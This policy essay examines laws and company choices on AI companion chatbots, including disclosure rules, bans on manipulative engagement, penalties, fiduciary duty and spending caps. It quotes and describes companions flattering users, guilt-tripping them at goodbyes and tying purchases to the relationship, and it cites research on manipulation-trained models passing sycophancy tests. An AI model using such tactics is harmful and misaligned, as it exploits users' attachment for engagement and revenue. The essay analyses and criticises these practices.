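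California's first companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to tell adults that a companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, by default, repeat the disclosure at least every three hours during a continuing chat. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The final text has no rule on advertising or engagement, and two other proposals did not become law. An earlier version required independent audits with public summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) also describes a ban on unpredictable rewards, which might have covered the paid random draws that some companion apps sell.

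The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice for users of every age, whether or not anyone would be misled. Users must see or hear it when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if they continue. Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, so a user with that habit would get the opening notice but never the reminder, even if she chatted for the full two hours in one sitting.

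Ana already knows that Leo is a machine, because she downloaded an app that sells AI characters and chose his job and temperament herself. Michal Luria observes that nearly all users know they are talking to a machine but still respond socially, which suggests that the knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. If so, a law that relies on notices telling users they are talking to an AI costs companies very little but also has little effect.

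Notices still have some use, because people can forget that they are talking to an AI, and some apps make this easier to forget. Linky mixes AI characters with apparent humans, and Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots contradicted the on-screen disclaimer. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), better known as SB 5, addresses this contradiction. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. The rule covers adults. It protects Ana when she seriously wants to know, even if she stopped noticing the banner months ago.

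In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus argues that a notice every three hours can't counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself as "I", which he calls the most powerful manipulative technique these products use. He is probably right that an occasional notice is weak by comparison. But a sentence like "I found two errors in your budget" isn't manipulative, and banning the first person would spoil the fiction for people who knowingly chose it. It makes more sense to forbid particular claims, such as a companion saying it was lonely all day.

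The larger gap is that these notices disclose that the companion is an AI, but not who profits from its recommendations. Ana may know that Leo is an AI and still not think about who profits when he recommends the yearly plan. A notice at that moment saying "the company that runs Leo earns more if you choose this" would be more useful to her. It would also weaken the pressure if it reduced sales. Suppose a recommendation with a $5 commission sells ten pillows per thousand users without a label and six with one. The label cuts the company's income from $50 to $30, which gives the company less reason to arrange the placement. No experiment has measured how such a label affects sales when people have known the companion for months.

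### Laws that forbid the profitable behavior

The 2026 laws go much further, but mainly for people under 18. Connecticut's SB 5 lists techniques that companies must try to prevent companions from using with minors. These include excessive praise, asking for a gift or purchase by suggesting that the relationship depends on it, and simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation or delete the account. Washington restricts similar "manipulative engagement techniques", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts both states with California's SB 243, which has no such rules.

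Lists like these match the most offensive replies in the 2025 audit of farewells quite closely. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly be a problem in Connecticut. The curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") is a less certain case because it simulates no distress, so the state would have to argue that the company designed it to discourage a break. Yet this hook kept people longest and annoyed them least. Similarly, Leo hints that he is cold and that the shop has a scarf, but he doesn't say that the relationship depends on the purchase. Under such a list, a company could drop its crudest tactics and keep the more profitable ones.

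Connecticut's law covers manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction", but a companion can become clingy through training or by imitating romantic fiction without anyone intending it. The law also requires a company's preventive measures only to "meet or exceed industry standards", which demands little if most of the industry manipulates its users. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* adds that terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" are not fully defined.

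New York's newer law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies regardless of intent. It prohibits features that generate flattery or sycophancy for minors, suggest that the companion has human emotions, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. It also bars the companion from using personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. This would stop a company from exploiting a teenager's confession a week later, but it would also prevent ordinary follow-up questions, such as how an exam went.

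#### Would the penalties outweigh the profit?

In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, recover the company's profits and have it destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Recovering profits alone is a weak deterrent. If the state catches one violation in ten and takes back only the gain from that one, the company still keeps 90% of the gains on average.

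The fines are much stronger. Suppose 30 manipulative goodbyes a month to a teenager on a metered app bring in an extra $0.81, the same as for Ana. A single $25,000 fine would cancel the gain from about 31,000 such months, or about 926,000 goodbyes. The tactic could therefore be unprofitable even if the state detects only a small share of violations, provided that the court imposes fines near the maximum.

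Private lawsuits add to the risk in some states. Washington lets users recover their actual losses, which a court can triple, but sets no minimum amount, according to Morgan Lewis. That is little help to someone who lost $5. Oregon provides for fixed damages, LexBlog reports, so a lawyer could more easily afford to take a case where each user lost little.

#### Time limits and audits in California

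On September 10, 2026, California enacted SB 1119, also called Adam's Law (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, companies must limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and disable most memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The companion may not use flattery out of proportion to the context, discourage breaks, or ask for purchases by presenting them as necessary to the relationship.

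The time limit has the clearest effect on the revenue formula because it caps *n*, the number of messages. A company gains nothing from a technique that would have kept a teenager talking into a third hour. This weakens the incentive under metered pricing and advertising. The limit matters less under a flat subscription, where the company profits from renewals rather than extra hours.

SB 1119 also requires an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue in its best month works out to about $64 million a year, and Chai earns about $40 million. The first audits will therefore cover the largest assistants but miss nearly every business that mainly sells companionship, unless a much larger company owns it.

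The new law could leave companies with fewer duties toward California's children for six months, unless another provision covers that period. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. The stronger replacement duties do not begin until July 1, 2027.

#### What the bans cost, and whom they leave out

DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's definition seems to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. Because developers can't reliably prevent every forbidden reply, the law might work as a ban on chatbots for anyone under 18. That would be a serious loss, since teenagers also use assistants for homework and practical questions. New York's ban on flattery carries a similar risk because it doesn't distinguish "great question" from praise designed to create dependence. California's law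 requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results, which may explain its broader support. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the law, though an analysis for the California Legislature (2026) lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the opponents of an earlier version.

These bans do little for Ana because she is an adult. California lets companies apply the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages, which would protect her too. But a company that earns more from an unrestricted Leo has a good reason to check her age and keep Leo unrestricted for her. New York's law has the same effect, so under either law the company can have Leo flatter Ana as much as it likes once she passes an age check.

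Federal policy adds some uncertainty. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little to regulate it.

### Rules that reach adults

Utah's law covers only mental health chatbots, but it directly affects how their makers earn money. The chatbots must clearly identify any advertisement in a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The company also can't use what someone says to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. If Ana told such a chatbot that she couldn't sleep, the company couldn't use that to advertise pillows to her. It would therefore lose its advertising motive for drawing out painful details.

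Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* points out an exception that partly undoes this restriction. A company may use the conversation to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. So it couldn't respond to Ana's insomnia with a pillow advertisement, but it could offer her an upgrade. Advocacy groups have accused Replika of timing its upgrade prompts to emotional moments, and those prompts matter more to a subscription business than advertisements for other products. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

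California's SB 1119 sets a looser rule for children. Companies can't target advertisements using personal information from the chat, but they can use an interest in goods or services that the child expresses in that session. The law also restricts advertising in conversation, except for recommendations the child explicitly asks for, and companies must label any advertisement they display. Ji and colleagues note that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill in Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would ban all chatbot advertising to minors. It is not yet law. A ban would remove the advertising motive, but also the money that pays for free access.

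The first part of Connecticut's SB 5, which has applied to adults since October, requires companies to give customers written notice before selling them an AI subscription. The notice must state the subscription's limits and whether the company can reduce or remove functions later. Such a notice would have been useful to Replika's subscribers in 2023, though it would not have prevented the company from removing erotic role-play that some had paid for a year in advance.

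Read literally, the same part forbids a company to renew a subscription or collect the fee until the customer has accepted the terms in writing. A court might decide that acceptance at sign-up is enough. If it isn't, the law would go beyond informing people and stop companies from charging subscribers who had forgotten to cancel. If 100 of an app's 1,000 subscribers had forgotten a $10 monthly plan, the company would lose up to $1,000 a month. But Ana would have to decide at each renewal whether to continue, just when a needy message from Leo would be worth most to the company, so the rule would work better alongside a ban on using the character to sell.

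The European Union's AI Act also protects adults. It forbids deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A fine that large would outweigh almost any gain from manipulation, but the threshold of significant harm probably excludes manipulating someone into buying a $5 scarf or chatting for another minute. From August 2026, the Act is also due to require that people be told they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on dark patterns and addictive design. It planned to publish a proposal at the end of 2026, which the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on, so companies will not have to comply for some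 time.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would prohibit providers of human-like AI services from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an emotional companion without obstruction. The rule against obstruction could cover the curiosity hook, which the American lists may miss, and would affect any revenue that grows with use.

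### Is wanting Ana back a conflict of interest?

Laws that list forbidden techniques will always leave some profitable ones out. Lawmakers could instead give companies a general duty of loyalty to their users. The law already imposes such a duty on fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that companies behind long-running assistants and companions are in a similar position.

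Lange's argument starts from the company's power over Leo's training, memory and personality, which Ana can neither inspect nor change. She also relies on the company more as she confides in Leo. Lange accepts that this kind of power does not by itself make the company a fiduciary, because employers have it over their staff without being fiduciaries. A relationship becomes fiduciary when one side undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on that. He argues that the company makes this undertaking by designing Leo to seem attentive, constant and concerned for Ana, whatever the terms of service say.

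Loyalty then forbids the company from letting its interest in engagement shape Leo at Ana's expense. Lange argues that the conflict of interest is wrong even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who invests a child's money in a business she profits from breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because the child was entitled to a judgment free of that interest. Similarly, if return visits influence how the company trains Leo, Ana can't rely on the company's judgment, even when all of Leo's advice is good.

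If courts accepted this, cases would be much easier to prove. The states suing OpenAI have to connect engagement to injuries. Under a duty of loyalty, a state could instead show that a retention target shaped the training, and internal records might be enough for that.

In Lange's view, a signal that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, and using them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a full conflict, which the company should eliminate if it can. Otherwise it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model, and by having outsiders review the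 training. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

One objection is that every business wants its customers back. A baker hopes customers will return, and a dentist earns more when patients keep their appointments. Few people would call this a betrayal, because the customers return for good bread and the patients for healthy teeth. A company that ignored retention might also fail to notice that its product had become useless.

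Lange can answer part of this. He allows companies to make a profit and consider commercial factors, and the baker never offered to look after Ana's interests. The dentist is a harder case, because dentists undertake to act for their patients and also profit from unnecessary treatment. Professional standards and second opinions give patients some protection. Patients can also be fairly sure that the dentist's advice wasn't adjusted, sentence by sentence, to use the wording that brought people back. Training can adjust a companion's responses in this way. Lange makes a similar point about financial advisers, whose commission is at least separate from the advice. A chatbot's engagement metric can directly shape what the chatbot says.

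The objection therefore seems to defeat the broadest claim, that wanting Ana to renew is itself disloyal, but not the narrower claim about training. Her renewal and her welfare often go together, but it becomes a problem when the company treats renewal as the measure of her welfare and trains Leo on it. Even this narrower claim would cast doubt on Meta's training for engagement and on the mental health chatbot Ash, whose makers compare system prompts mainly by whether new users return the next day. Meta and Ash's makers could reply that return visits are the best available sign of benefit, but they would then have to show how closely return visits match benefit.

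The theory could also make it harder for a company to make its assistant more honest. Lange describes a company that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for people, even though it expects engagement to fall. He thinks this could breach another duty, good faith, because users never authorized the company to change their assistant to fit its own view of what is good for them. A company might therefore seem to need Ana's permission to make Leo more honest, although Lange also regards flattery as a breach of candor, so correcting it should be easier to justify than a general change of personality. The company could tell Ana in advance and let her choose Leo's tone, while refusing to offer a version that lies to her.

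Lange presents these duties as a guide to how companies should organize themselves, not as a new right to sue. Until a law or contract adopts them, a company can ignore them without losing money.

### What companies can change themselves

A company can weaken the pressure without waiting for a law. Its options differ in how much income it gives up and in whether outsiders can verify that it has kept its commitments.

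| Choice | Main cost to the company | Who has adopted it | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisements or paid recommendations | All advertising income | Anthropic has promised it for Claude | Advertisements yes, paid recommendations no |
| No engagement signals in training | Some retention | No company has publicly demonstrated it | Only with access to training records |
| Honest exits | Extra messages under metered pricing | Flourish never manipulated in the 2025 audit | Yes |
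| A monthly spending cap | Income from the heaviest spenders | No major companion app seems to have one | Yes |
| Sycophancy tests before launch | Delays, and sometimes a version users like | OpenAI has promised them, and Ash's maker tests new prompts | Partly |
| Outside audits | Fees, staff time and access | Large companies must have them in California by 2029 | Only through published summaries |

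A promise to carry no advertisements would cost almost nothing for an app that already relies on subscriptions, but it would have cost Character.AI nearly half of its revenue in August 2026. The company would then have had to charge more, cut its costs or sell more subscriptions, so the pressure on honest behavior could have shifted from advertising to subscription renewals.

A spending cap changes the incentive more reliably. In the earlier metered example, the company's margin doubles from $8 to $16 if Leo keeps Ana talking for a second 1,000 messages in the month. If messages are free after she has spent $10, the extra conversation instead lowers the margin from $8 to $6. Beyond the cap, metered pricing works like a flat subscription, so the company earns nothing from a quarrel that uses up Ana's messages.

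A monthly spending cap would reduce revenue from the company's biggest spenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 980 spent $1 a month and 20 spent $49. A $20 cap would cut total revenue by 30%, from $1,960 to $1,380, which is probably why companies don't offer caps. A cap would probably also do some good, because those 20 people are the ones a company has most reason to exploit. Some of them can easily afford to spend more than $20, so the company could let users raise their own limit after a delay of a day or two. Anyone with a test account could confirm that the cap worked.

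The cheapest improvement is for companions to answer goodbyes honestly and let users leave. By the earlier estimate, letting Ana leave costs the company less than a dollar a month under metered pricing and nothing under a flat fee. Researchers can check how apps respond by sending the same goodbyes to each one and publishing the replies. They should include messages about cancelling, because apps may treat those differently. When Rauh and colleagues told the five apps in their audit that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" They sent only single messages, so this doesn't show how often such replies occur.

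Keeping engagement signals out of training would address the problem closer to its source, but it is difficult to verify and easy to do only partly. Chai's reward models clearly improved retention, so a company that gave up such a model could lose a noticeable part of its growth. It might also remove the signals from training but still release whichever version brings the most people back, which would preserve the same pressure. A useful promise would cover both training and release decisions, and would name the excluded signals, including return visits and purchases. "We don't optimize for time spent" would still allow a company to optimize for either of those. Regulators could also enforce a precise public promise, since a company that breaks it may have deceived its customers.

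Sycophancy tests before launch give managers a reason to reject a version that scores best on engagement. Their value depends on whether a bad result can stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though its testers had raised concerns. Outsiders can run their own sycophancy tests, but Williams and colleagues found that models trained to manipulate a small number of susceptible users often passed standard tests. A company could make its tests more convincing by setting the pass mark in advance and publishing every result, including those for versions it rejected.

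Outside auditors could check what the public can't see, such as the signals used in training, the weight of each one, and the figures managers saw when they chose a version. California's audits will cover some of the relevant behavior, including flattery and relationship-based purchases, but only in relation to children, and the full reports will stay confidential. The company will also choose and pay its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again in two years has a reason to please the company, so the state would do better to assign auditors itself.
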